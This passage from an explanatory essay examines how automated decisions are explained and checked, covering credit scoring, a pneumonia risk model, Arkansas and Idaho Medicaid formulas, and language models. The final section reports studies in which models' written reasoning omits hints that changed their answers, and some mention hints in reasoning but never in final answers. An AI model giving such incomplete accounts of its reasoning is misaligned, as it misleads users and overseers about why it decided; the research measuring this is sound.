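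In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether others were lying, knowing an AI model's overall accuracy and its confidence in each case. This information discouraged them from blindly following the model when it accused someone, but they also rejected confident accusations that they should have accepted.

Numbers can also impress people who don't know what they mean. In *The Who in Explainable AI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues showed people three simulated robots that did the same things but explained them differently. One gave its reasons in words, one only announced what it was doing, and one displayed the numbers that determined its actions. People with and without a background in AI had "unwarranted faith in numbers", and those with the background were more inclined to trust the numbers too much. A bare credit score could have a similar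 effect. A default rate at least refers to something people can picture, such as 12 out of 100 borrowers defaulting.

Most participants in these experiments were deciding whether to take an AI's advice. None judged a refusal while seeing the default rate of similar borrowers, so the experiments do not test what Nora would do with her 11.9%. The closest evidence is the trial with student-loan borrowers, who saw their scores but no default rates.

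A fifth group in the FCA trial could have tested this, but the result would depend on which track record people saw. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of all borrowers with a recent debt collection account missed a payment, but only 8% of those who also earned more than £100,000 did. The 40% figure would make refusing the applicant who earned £180,000 look sound, and might mislead people just as the rule did, while the 8% figure would show them what the algorithm had failed to take into account.

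## Doctors checking the rules of a pneumonia risk model

In the FCA trial, people who could read the lender's rule were worse at noticing when it was bad. Another option is to have experts in the field review a system's rules, usually before anyone relies on it. The best-known argument for this comes from medicine, where a model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma.

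### A true pattern that could have killed patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s research project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Home treatment is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, whose weights nobody could read as rules. The researchers also tried a method that produces readable rules, and one rule assigned a lower risk of death to patients with a history of asthma. These patients did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which worked well. But if a hospital had used the prediction to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the treatment that kept their death rate low.

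The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they worried about similar faults they hadn't seen. Pregnant women might also receive intensive treatment, for instance, and a network might have learned to treat pregnancy as protective.

They therefore chose logistic regression, the kind of model Lender A uses. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct that by changing one weight. Logistic regression was less accurate than the neural network on the usual measure, the AUC. This is the share of correctly ranked pairs, which also underlies the Gini coefficient, with each pair made up of one patient who died and one who survived. On one of the project's datasets, the AUC was 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression.

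### How an additive model shows what it has learned

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to another of the project's datasets with a generalized additive model, or GAM. A logistic model gives age a single weight, so each extra year changes the log-odds of death by the same amount. A GAM replaces the weight with a curve that it learns from the data:

log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

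Here β₀ is a constant, and each f is the curve for one feature. A doctor could calculate a patient's risk by reading the height of each curve at the patient's value for that feature, adding the heights to β₀, and converting the total into a probability with the formula used for Nora's loan.

The age curve is flat at about −0.27 until 50, crosses zero at around 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. If nothing else differs, an 86-year-old therefore has nearly twice a 50-year-old's odds of dying. Asthma has only two possible values, so its graph has just two points. The point for patients with asthma is lower, which means the model predicts a lower risk of death for them. A doctor can see this problem on the graph without knowing how the computer fitted the model.

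An extended version, the GA2M, adds terms for pairs of features, and people can view each term as a coloured map. Caruana and colleagues' model used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. One of them showed that cancer raised the risk most for the youngest patients.

The dataset had 46 features for each of 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom died. The researchers fitted the models to 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They also built models to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using about 196,000 patients for fitting and 101,000 for testing.

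| Model | Readable? | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GAM | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The readable GA2M did best at predicting pneumonia risk and nearly tied for first at predicting hospital readmission. The table leaves out the old neural networks, but AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, reports that the new model was as accurate as the best of those networks.

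The curves also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care, and recommend investigating this before anyone edits the terms. The 1990s researchers had missed both patterns even though they also had readable models, so a readable model doesn't guarantee that its readers will find every fault.

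Larger models are harder to check. The hospital readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues accept that experts can't examine that many carefully. They suggest sorting the terms by importance. But a term that affects few patients may hardly change the AUC, so a rule that is dangerous for a small group could rank low.

### Why a good track record would not have helped

Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the asthma problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70 of 1,000 asthmatic patients died and the model gave each of them a risk of 7%. The model would be perfectly calibrated for this group, because the test patients had received intensive care, like the patients it learned from. If a doctor deleted the asthma term and the predictions rose to 10%, the model would fit the hospitals' records less closely but be safer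 to use.

An empirical explanation would therefore have falsely reassured an asthmatic patient. It would be true that only 7 in 100 patients like her had died, but the earlier patients had been in intensive care and the hospital was about to send her home. A track record reflects the treatment people received at the time, so it can mislead badly when the score is going to change that treatment.

The same thing could happen in lending. Suppose Lender A's staff used to phone every customer with a short credit history before each payment was due. Those customers might default less than others, and a model would count a short history in their favour. If the lender then stopped the calls, defaults would rise. An employee who remembered the calls could explain the odd result in advance. Otherwise, the lender would learn of the problem from default rates only after customers had missed payments.

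Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, imagines a model trained on a million patients with an AUC of 0.95 and argues that it still isn't safe until a human expert can understand and edit it. The pneumonia case largely supports this, because medical knowledge exposed the danger, not a statistical test. A carefully supervised trial might also have exposed it, but would have put patients at risk.

### What approving a rule leaves unchecked

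A doctor who wants to correct the asthma term has to decide how much to change it. The hospital's records offer little help because they include few asthmatic patients who went without intensive care. For a patient whose risk would otherwise be 10%, a term of +0.1 gives 10.9% and a term of +1.0 gives 23.2%. Both values are consistent with asthma making pneumonia more dangerous, but a hospital that admits patients at 15% would send this patient home with the smaller term and admit her with the larger one.

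Similarly, a credit expert would probably approve the rules of both of Nora's lenders, since short credit histories and heavily used cards do go with more defaults. But that approval would not show which lender's weights are right, whether 10% is a sensible cut-off, or that the bureau still lists a balance she has paid off.

*Can Physician Expertise Improve Machine Learning Identification of Delirium?* (2026) reports that the features its hospital model relied on made clinical sense. But the model underestimated how common delirium was in both phases of the study and missed many cases. Some of its strongest signals came from diagnoses, so it was better at detecting delirium from routine hospital data than at giving early warning. A doctor could easily approve a link between those diagnoses and delirium without noticing either problem.

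Errors in one person's data need a separate check, because even perfect treatment rules can be applied to wrong facts. In *Expertise Is What We Want* (2025), a clinician reviewed 12,532 facts that an AI system had extracted from the records of 100 cancer patients, processing each record twice. The clinician made valid corrections to 1.3% of the facts and wrongly changed another 0.1%. The system extracted about 63 facts each time it processed a record, so there were about 0.8 valid corrections each time.

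The curves themselves also pose a difficulty. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) show that when features carry overlapping information, additive models can predict about equally well while showing different patterns. In one test with artificial data, they replaced a feature that directly affected the outcome with a closely related one, and the typical prediction error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539.

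Suppose a lender's model uses two features that always occur together in its past data, such as a high card balance and high card use. The model could give them weights of +0.3 and +0.3, or +0.9 and −0.3. Both pairs add up to +0.6, so each past borrower's score is the same with either pair. An expert would approve the first pair and object to the second, because its negative weight seems to count high card use in the borrower's favor. The choice would matter only for a new applicant who had one feature without the other, and the old data can't show which weights would be right for her.

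Zhang and colleagues suggest showing experts several good models instead of one. This would at least show which curves depend on an arbitrary choice, but it would also give the experts more to read when they already find one model difficult.

### How well people read the charts

Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), tested whether data scientists could find faults by using tools designed to reveal them. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built these problems into a task based on US census data from 1994, in which a model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and the model. Six used a GAM and its curves, and five used SHAP charts for a model made of boosted decision trees.

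The researchers asked a question about each of the six problems and counted a problem as found if the participant showed any confusion or suspicion. Participants still found only about two and a half on average.

| Problem | Found by |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the high earners had their age replaced with 38 | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Two features both recorded education | 3 of 11 |
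| Working hours came in arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| A model built on 1994 data might not suit the present | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty wrong predictions were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

Because of the false ages, the predicted chance of a high income jumped at age 38. One participant saw this on the curve and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

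The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists, using the same data and tools. About half saw charts altered to show the least important features as the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less willing to put it into use. Across the survey, about two thirds rated the model as more ready than not. Depending on the chart, only 2% to 6% could accurately explain what its score axis meant.

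In the survey, people who used the GAM read the charts more accurately and with less effort than people who used SHAP, and were more suspicious of the model when the charts had been altered. That is some evidence for readable models, but several of the researchers, including Caruana, had helped develop the GAM tool. They had no obvious reason, though, to exaggerate how often people misused it.

These participants were experts in models, not in incomes, and a lung specialist reading a pneumonia curve would know far more about the subject. But knowledge can also help people explain away a fault. Harmanpreet Kaur told MIT Technology Review, in *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020), that it was a surprise when participants made up stories to account for odd patterns in the data. A doctor might have approved the asthma rule by reasoning that people with asthma watch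 their breathing and seek help early. Caruana and colleagues themselves suggest that a small jump in risk at 67 might reflect retirement, though they add that such details could be due to chance.

Recent work makes it easier for specialists to change a model but offers less evidence about what they overlook. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) corrects a GAM's learned curves using knowledge of how the ground moves sideways in earthquakes, without retraining the whole model. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) proposes removing or adding terms on expert advice and accepts that this can reduce accuracy. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten doctors rated a chart of the main risk factors for heart disease 4.5 out of 5 for clarity and usefulness. Those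 ratings can't show whether the doctors would have caught a dangerous pattern. It would be better to plant known faults in a medical model, as Kaur and colleagues did with the census data, and count how many the doctors found.

### Rudin's case against unreadable models

Experts can check a model's rules only if it has rules they can read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. One reason is that an explanation from a second model may not match the original model, which Babic and Cohen also stress. Rudin's other reasons concern the people who use the scores.

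People who use a model's score often have information that the model doesn't use. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, does not include how serious the current crime is. A judge who sees only the score may assume that it already includes this, but a judge who could read the model would see that it doesn't and take the crime into account separately.

Another reason is that complicated models give people more chances to enter something wrongly. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks get 1% of them wrong, the chance of at least one mistake on a form is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%. With only three, it would be 3%. Rudin compares COMPAS with a short list of rules that predicts a new arrest from age, sex and the number of past offences, and finds that the two are about equally accurate on data from a Florida county.

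Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, and adds that analysts who can read a model can more easily find and fix problems in the data. On a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset, but performance improved significantly when analysts cleaned up the data after reading the results.

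In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a statement to the US Senate, Rudin applies this to lending. On loan data that FICO supplied for a competition, newer methods produced models that fit on an index card and were as accurate as deep learning. Rudin wants the law to allow opaque models in decisions such as home loans and bail only when no equally accurate interpretable model is possible.

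Older evidence from the credit industry supports the same conclusion. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes Bruce Hoadley, who designed scoring models at FICO, then called Fair Isaac. Hoadley found that models with 27 to 36 features performed equally well, and that making them more complex did not improve them. FICO sold readable scorecards, so it had an interest in that finding, but it also had good reason to want them to be accurate.

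The main reply is that interpretable models are less accurate on some data. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets. One of the models was the explainable boosting machine, a later version of Caruana and colleagues' GA2M. It ranked well below the leaders when every model was tuned as well as possible, and its rating implies that the top model would beat it on about 83% of datasets.

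How much accuracy a GA2M loses varies widely. When it predicted the noise a wing section makes in an airflow, its typical error was 1.94 decibels, compared with 1.07 for the best model. This is probably because additive models struggle when the outcome depends on many features acting together, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains. A GA2M can show how features combine only in pairs.

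On the public dataset of 150,000 borrowers that Chi and Birbil used, the explainable boosting machine had an AUC of 0.865 and the best models 0.867, which means the best models ranked only about two more pairs of borrowers in every thousand correctly. Plain linear models did worse, at 0.841, so a lender might lose more accuracy by insisting on one. But Erickson and colleagues did not let analysts create better features from the data, which is how Rudin expects simple models to catch up.

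Rudin concedes that good interpretable models take more expertise and computing time to build, and that companies may earn less from a formula anyone can copy. A weaker version of the proposal would let companies keep opaque models if they reported how accurate the interpretable alternatives were. For those 150,000 borrowers, a lender would then have to justify using a model that no credit expert could read on the grounds that it got two more pairs in a thousand right.

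## The Arkansas formula that cut home-care hours

In January 2016 Arkansas began using a formula designed by health researchers to decide how many hours of home care elderly and disabled people would get each week. The formula was a fixed flowchart rather than machine learning, so anyone who followed it on paper should have got the same answer as the computer. The computer gave hundreds of people the wrong answer, and the mistakes came out only after recipients sued. Expert rule-checking failed to protect people even here, where it should have worked if it can work without other safeguards.

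### From a nurse's judgement to 23 groups

Arkansas's ARChoices programme pays aides to help people wash, dress and eat so that they can stay out of nursing homes. It is part of Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a handout from around 2017 for recipients, explains how the state set their hours. Until 2013 a nurse visited, asked roughly 30 questions and decided how much care the person needed. Younger disabled people could get up to 56 hours a week and people over 65 about 48. In 2013 the state introduced a questionnaire with more than 280 questions, but the nurse still decided the hours. From 2016 the nurse only recorded the answers, and software worked out the hours.

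Lecher (2018) explains in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* that only about 60 of the answers count. They cover illnesses, treatments, and how much help the person needs with tasks such as eating or using the toilet. The nurse generally scores each task from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent). The flowchart then puts the person in one of 23 groups, and everyone in a group gets the same number of hours.

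InterRAI, an international non-profit network of health researchers, designed the groups, but the state set the hours for each one. According to Legal Aid, the state admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it used to set them. An expert could therefore approve every branch of the flowchart without knowing whether the hours at the end were enough. Recipients also could not have got the second half of an empirical explanation, in this case evidence of how much care people in their group turned out to need.

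A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a sound set of rules can still produce a wrong result. Suppose a flowchart assigns home-care hours based on whether a person has cerebral palsy, a condition that affects movement, and whether she scores at least 4 for everyday tasks. Someone with cerebral palsy gets 45 hours if she scores 4 or more and 30 if she scores less. Someone without it gets 32 hours for the higher score and 20 for the lower. Ruth, an invented recipient, has cerebral palsy and should score 4, so she should get 45 hours.

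| | What the software uses | Ruth's weekly hours |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake | Cerebral palsy, score 4 | 45 |
| The nurse enters the wrong score | Cerebral palsy, score 3 | 30 |
| The software ignores the diagnosis | No cerebral palsy, score 4 | 32 |

Ruth could spot the wrong score in a copy of her answers. But if the software ignores her diagnosis, the flowchart and every answer in her file are correct. To find the mistake, someone has to apply the flowchart to her answers and compare the result with the computer's.

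The real flowchart could be just as sensitive to one answer. Lecher reports that some people lost dozens of hours of care a month because they scored a 3 instead of a 4 on a single item.

### What happened when someone recalculated Ethel Jacobs's hours

In May 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services found that the new system had cut the hours of 47% of recipients, or about 4,000 people. Officials said that a substantial share of people had gained hours, but Legal Aid says they produced no figures on the size of the cuts or the increases.

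Ethel Jacobs was one of those who lost hours. She was 90 and bedridden, with advanced dementia and a feeding tube. Aides looked after her while her son was at work. Legal Aid of Arkansas (2016) reports that the new system cut her care from 46 to 35 hours a week, or from about nine hours a day to seven over five working days.

Recipients learned their new hours but could not find out the reason for them. According to Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who represented Jacobs, nurses told people, "It's not me; it's the computer." De Liban learned of the algorithm only after filing the lawsuit. The director and senior staff of the state's division for older people testified that they did not understand it and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it.

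At the trial in October 2016, De Liban asked Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who heads InterRAI, whether he could work out a person's group from her assessment. Fries went through Jacobs's answers. After a break, a lawyer for the state told the court that the department had been using the wrong calculation and would restore her hours.

In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled for Jacobs on the notice the state had given her, but rejected her claim that the state had no ascertainable standards. The two rulings are consistent because a flowchart is a precise standard even if nobody tells recipients what it contains. The state later began sending people lists of the answers that had changed since their last assessment.

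Such a list helps someone whose nurse has wrongly recorded an improvement. It would not have helped Ruth if the software ignored her cerebral palsy, because her answers might have been the same as the year before. She would have needed a list of the answers the software used, the group it put her in, and the steps that led from those answers to that group.

### Two mistakes in the software

The problem in the Jacobs case came from the Center for Information Management, the state's software supplier. Lecher reports that the company had mistakenly used a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes problems. Fries later told the state that this error had hurt about 19% of all recipients. The Associated Press (2018) puts the number of recipients at about 8,000, so the error hurt roughly 1,500 people.

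Fries denied that leaving out diabetes was an error. New York used the same version of the formula, and he thought the choice between the two versions was very close, although his report called the other a "slightly better" match for Arkansas. He may be right about the programme as a whole, but Arkansas had not deliberately chosen its version, and a small difference in how well a formula fits thousands of people can still mean a large difference in hours for one of them.

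The other mistake, which is harder to defend, was that the software did not handle cerebral palsy correctly. It gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. The company's president called it "an error on our part". The Markup (2020) reports that advocates discovered both problems during the litigation.

These were mistakes in applying the rules, whereas the asthma rule in the pneumonia model was dangerous even when the computer applied it perfectly. A doctor in Arkansas could have read and approved the rule on cerebral palsy with no way of knowing that the software did something else.

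Arkansas cut Tammy Dobbs's home care from 56 hours a week to 32 in 2016, though her condition had not improved. Dobbs has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair. The state restored her hours after the federal ruling, cut them again after changing its notices, and restored them a second time while she was appealing. De Liban says the second restoration came around the time the cerebral palsy mistake became known and suspects a connection, but the state did not give that as the reason.

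Appeals rarely worked. At one point before the ruling, 196 people had appealed and nine had won, most of them Legal Aid clients who won on procedural grounds. A hearing let people show that the nurse had recorded something wrongly or that they needed more care, but it was a poor way to discover a software fault that the department itself didn't know about. Yet in emails that Lecher saw, officials suggested that people who had not appealed had given up their right to object. One official eventually wrote that compensating them felt like the right thing to do.

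The department could have found both mistakes without disclosing anything to recipients. It could have invented a few hundred test cases, with at least one for every diagnosis that counts, and asked InterRAI to work out the correct groups. Any difference between InterRAI's groups and the software's would have revealed a fault. The case shows that when experts approve a set of rules, someone still has to check the results the software produces.

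### Idaho's budget formula

In Idaho, the formula itself was faulty. The state gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for care in the community. In 2011 it introduced a new formula, and some budgets fell by as much as 42%, according to the complaint quoted by Courthouse News. The state's letters gave the new amount without explaining the decrease, according to the legal database Midpage. The ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties organisation that represents the recipients, says the state called its formula a trade secret until a lawsuit forced it to reveal how the calculation worked.

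The main findings in the case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, are in the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016). An assessor visits each person and records their needs, and software converts those needs into a dollar amount. The software starts with a fixed amount and adds or subtracts money for each answer. For a woman whom the court calls K.C., the fixed amount was $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which brought the total to $30,167.94 before other adjustments.

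This is the same kind of sum that Lender A used for Nora. K.C. could check the addition, but she could not tell from it whether $3,190.68 was the right amount to subtract for her age. The state had derived such amounts from past records, and the lawsuit revealed how bad those records were.

The state started with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010. It threw out about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong, and another 643 had a Medicaid number that matched nothing in the state's systems. One record listed a participant's budget as $24 million. In the end, the statistical software could use 733 records, or about one in five.

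The state replied that 733 records were enough for a statistically sound result. That could be true if the lost records resembled the rest. But the state's own analyst found that one region had far fewer records than its size warranted, probably because record-keeping there had changed, so the formula may have fitted some parts of the state better than others. The ACLU says the state's testing had found regional differences that nobody could explain, and that outside experts found fundamental flaws in the formula's structure.

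State officials estimated that the formula gave 10% to 15% of people too little, or between 360 and 540 of the roughly 3,600 participants. The state pointed out that people spent less than their budgets on average, but that average does not show whether each person's budget was large enough. The state had never checked how many people's budgets were too small. It also knew that it should recalculate the formula every year and had not done so, although a manager testified that lawyers had advised against testing or improving it during the lawsuit.

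Before the state abolished its procedure for reconsidering budgets, employees had raised 62% of those they reviewed. The court took this as a further reason to doubt the formula. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because people whose budgets were clearly too low were probably the most likely to ask for a review.

The court held that the formula was so unreliable that it violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The Idaho case is therefore good evidence that disclosure can expose bad data, but the court did not settle the statistical dispute between the two sides' experts over how to repair the formula.

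Idaho's case, unlike Arkansas's, also shows that a careful expert could have found many of the formula's faults before anyone used it, by examining how the state built it. State employees knew about some of the faults, but the state kept using the formula until recipients went to court.

Idaho's process also left room for errors in individual cases. Part of the assessment came from a copyrighted booklet in which assessors rated how well a person could do everyday tasks. They copied scores from 13 pages onto a worksheet and added them up, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Recipients could look at the questions and answers but could not copy them or use the booklet at an appeal hearing. The publisher feared that disclosure would reduce sales and let people prepare their answers in advance. The court thought people had to be able to show where the assessor had gone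 wrong, and that the state could meet the publisher's concerns by disclosing only the pages needed and restricting their use.

### Who could use what the states disclosed

A person can dispute a wrong entry in her credit file because she knows her own debts. Most people in these programmes could not have found and disputed an error in a 16-page flowchart or a spreadsheet of regression data. Even De Liban said the Arkansas system made no sense to him at first.

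Penny Klossner, who coordinated services for recipients, told the Idaho court that none of her clients could handle an appeal without help and that most could not read the notice. An appeal took hours of gathering documents and persuading witnesses to come, and the hearing itself usually lasted two to four hours. The state expected families and coordinators to help, but did not specifically pay coordinators for work on appeals. In March 2015, 859 participants had no guardian and did not live with a close relative.

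The lawsuits were expensive too. Justia's public docket for *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* shows that the judge awarded Legal Aid $75,780 for 378.9 hours of lawyers' work in the Jacobs case, plus $8,007.30 in costs. In Idaho, the recipients' lawyers received an interim award of $400,234.26 for four years' work, including their investigation of the formula.

Fries's part in the Jacobs case suggests that expertise alone isn't enough to catch errors. He knew the algorithm better than almost anyone and could tell that her result was wrong once he had her answers, but he had no reason to look at her case until her lawyer asked. He thought the public would have to trust that "a bunch of smart people" had determined the right approach. People could reasonably trust InterRAI's research and still want someone to check the company that turned it into software.

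Recipients need two kinds of help. A caseworker or lawyer who has the person's answers, the rules and a correct copy of the calculation can find a mistake in that person's result, and may then discover that it affects many others. Finding faults like Idaho's takes a statistician with access to thousands of records, because nobody could tell from K.C.'s budget alone that the state had discarded most of its data.

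The Idaho court went some way towards providing the first kind. It ordered the state to plan how to get a commitment from a competent helper for every participant before confirming a cut. The helper could be a relative, a guardian or a volunteer, but the state could no longer assume that someone would come forward. The court also ordered a plan for improving the formula and testing it regularly. It did not order a statistician for each participant, which would make little sense when one good analysis could serve them all.

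### What the states did next

The federal ruling for Jacobs left the Arkansas formula in place. In January 2017, seven other recipients sued in state court. They said the formula had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's case summary, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. The harms they attributed to the cuts included going without food and staying in soiled clothes, according to Midpage. That November, the state supreme court upheld a temporary order protecting their hours.

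On 14 May 2018 the trial court banned the state from using the formula for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the court found that the public notice for the rule had not described the nature and significance of the change. The ban therefore concerned how the state had introduced the formula, and would have applied even if the software had no errors.

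Arkansas could not go back to relying on nurses' judgement. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports that the federal Medicaid agency told the state it would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". That position is defensible, since two nurses might give the same person different hours. But a nurse who could depart from the formula might have questioned a result that gave a bedridden woman less care than before.

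The state instead adopted a method that estimates how many minutes of help a person needs with each task, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. That should be easier to check, because someone who gets 15 minutes for a bath knows whether it takes 30. But *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the recipients' side, says that the new system found 30% of the people in the programme ineligible for any care, and that many lost their care before they could appeal.

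Three of them sued the officials responsible. In 2022 a federal appeals court let the case go ahead, holding that people have a clearly established right to adequate, specific notice of a reduction, according to Midpage's summary. The state settled in 2023 for $460,000 and agreed to fix the appeals process, explain cuts better and keep key statistics, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023). The state has since added sections to its provider manual that explain how assessment answers lead to a level of care in ARChoices, which appear on the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Personal Care and Arkansas Independent Assessment Provider Manuals* page.

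Idaho has moved more slowly. In a 2016 settlement it agreed to develop a new system with advice from recipients and their families. It considered a different assessment, but the publisher would not let recipients see the manual. Lutz (2023), in *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit*, reports that a judge told the state to disclose the manual to people who ask for it in a budget appeal, or find another supplier. The court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the process. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state has still not introduced a fair system.

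Other states are now adopting InterRAI's tools. *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (KFF Health News, September 2026) summarised an NBC News report that nearly 900 people with developmental disabilities in Nebraska had lost funding after the state adopted one of them, and that Ohio and Indiana were introducing it too. Those cuts do not prove that Nebraska's software is faulty, but an independent expert could check by recalculating a sample of the cases by hand, as Fries did for Jacobs.

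## Language models that write reasons for their own decisions

Brant Fries could check Ethel Jacobs's hours because the Arkansas flowchart allows only one correct result for a given set of answers. Nobody can retrace the decision of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT, this way. The model produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next, using billions of learned numbers that do not correspond to rules a person could follow. But unlike a flowchart, it can write a clear explanation of any decision it makes.

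Employers already use language models to screen applicants. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) cites as examples LinkedIn and Indeed, which process hundreds of millions of candidate profiles, and the recruitment start-ups Mercor and Paradox. A language model can add a paragraph of reasons to its rating of an applicant, unlike Eightfold's Match Score, which is only a number.

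A language model can also explain a decision that another system made. *Leveraging Generative AI for Human Understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a loan officer could use one to explain decisions to applicants.

### Why the reasons are one more output

Suppose a language model reads Nora's loan application and writes "refuse", and she asks why. The model then runs again on the conversation, which now includes "refuse", and predicts a suitable continuation. Explanations of refused loans often mention short credit histories and high card use, so the model will probably mention them too. No step in this procedure checks how the first run arrived at "refuse".

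Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that the reasons a language model gives for its answer deserve no more trust than the answer itself, whether or not the user asks for both in one message. Sarkar gives the example of New York lawyers who cited court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and appeared in legal databases.

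A model's account of how it reached an answer can differ from what it did. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes research that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. The model partly relied on a memorised pattern for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. That method gives the right answer, 95, but the model's account left out the memorised pattern.

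Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text can affect the answer, because the model uses it as input while producing the rest. It is better evidence of how the model reached its answer than reasons written afterwards, but it can still leave things out. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that miscalculates one side of a triangle as 16 and then uses the correct length, 13, without mentioning the change.

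### Hints that change the answer

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning omits something that influenced its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with running the foundational experiment in 2023. In one version, they arranged the options so that the correct answer always appeared in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% and that the models' explanations never mentioned the order of the options.

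In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test two models that write out long reasoning. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a detailed explanation isn't necessarily complete.

Some newer results are better. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly downloadable models on 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 35,856 runs. According to one AI judge, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. A second method, which searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to three other AI judges, put the average at 82.6%.

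| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to one AI judge | Acknowledged, according to keywords and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
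| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most for the hint that gives a professor's opinion. The keyword search counted any mention of an expert's opinion, whereas the single judge checked whether the reasoning relied on it. A model can mention the professor's opinion and then present its answer as the result of independent reasoning. The measurement also depends on the hint's wording. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of Young's hints, which were more explicit than Chen and colleagues'.

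By a rough keyword count, models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in its reasoning 93% of the time and never in its answers. This is the most important result for consumers, because a refused applicant would normally receive only the final answer. Young thinks the models suppress the information, but they were asked only to select an option, so they may have been keeping their answers short.

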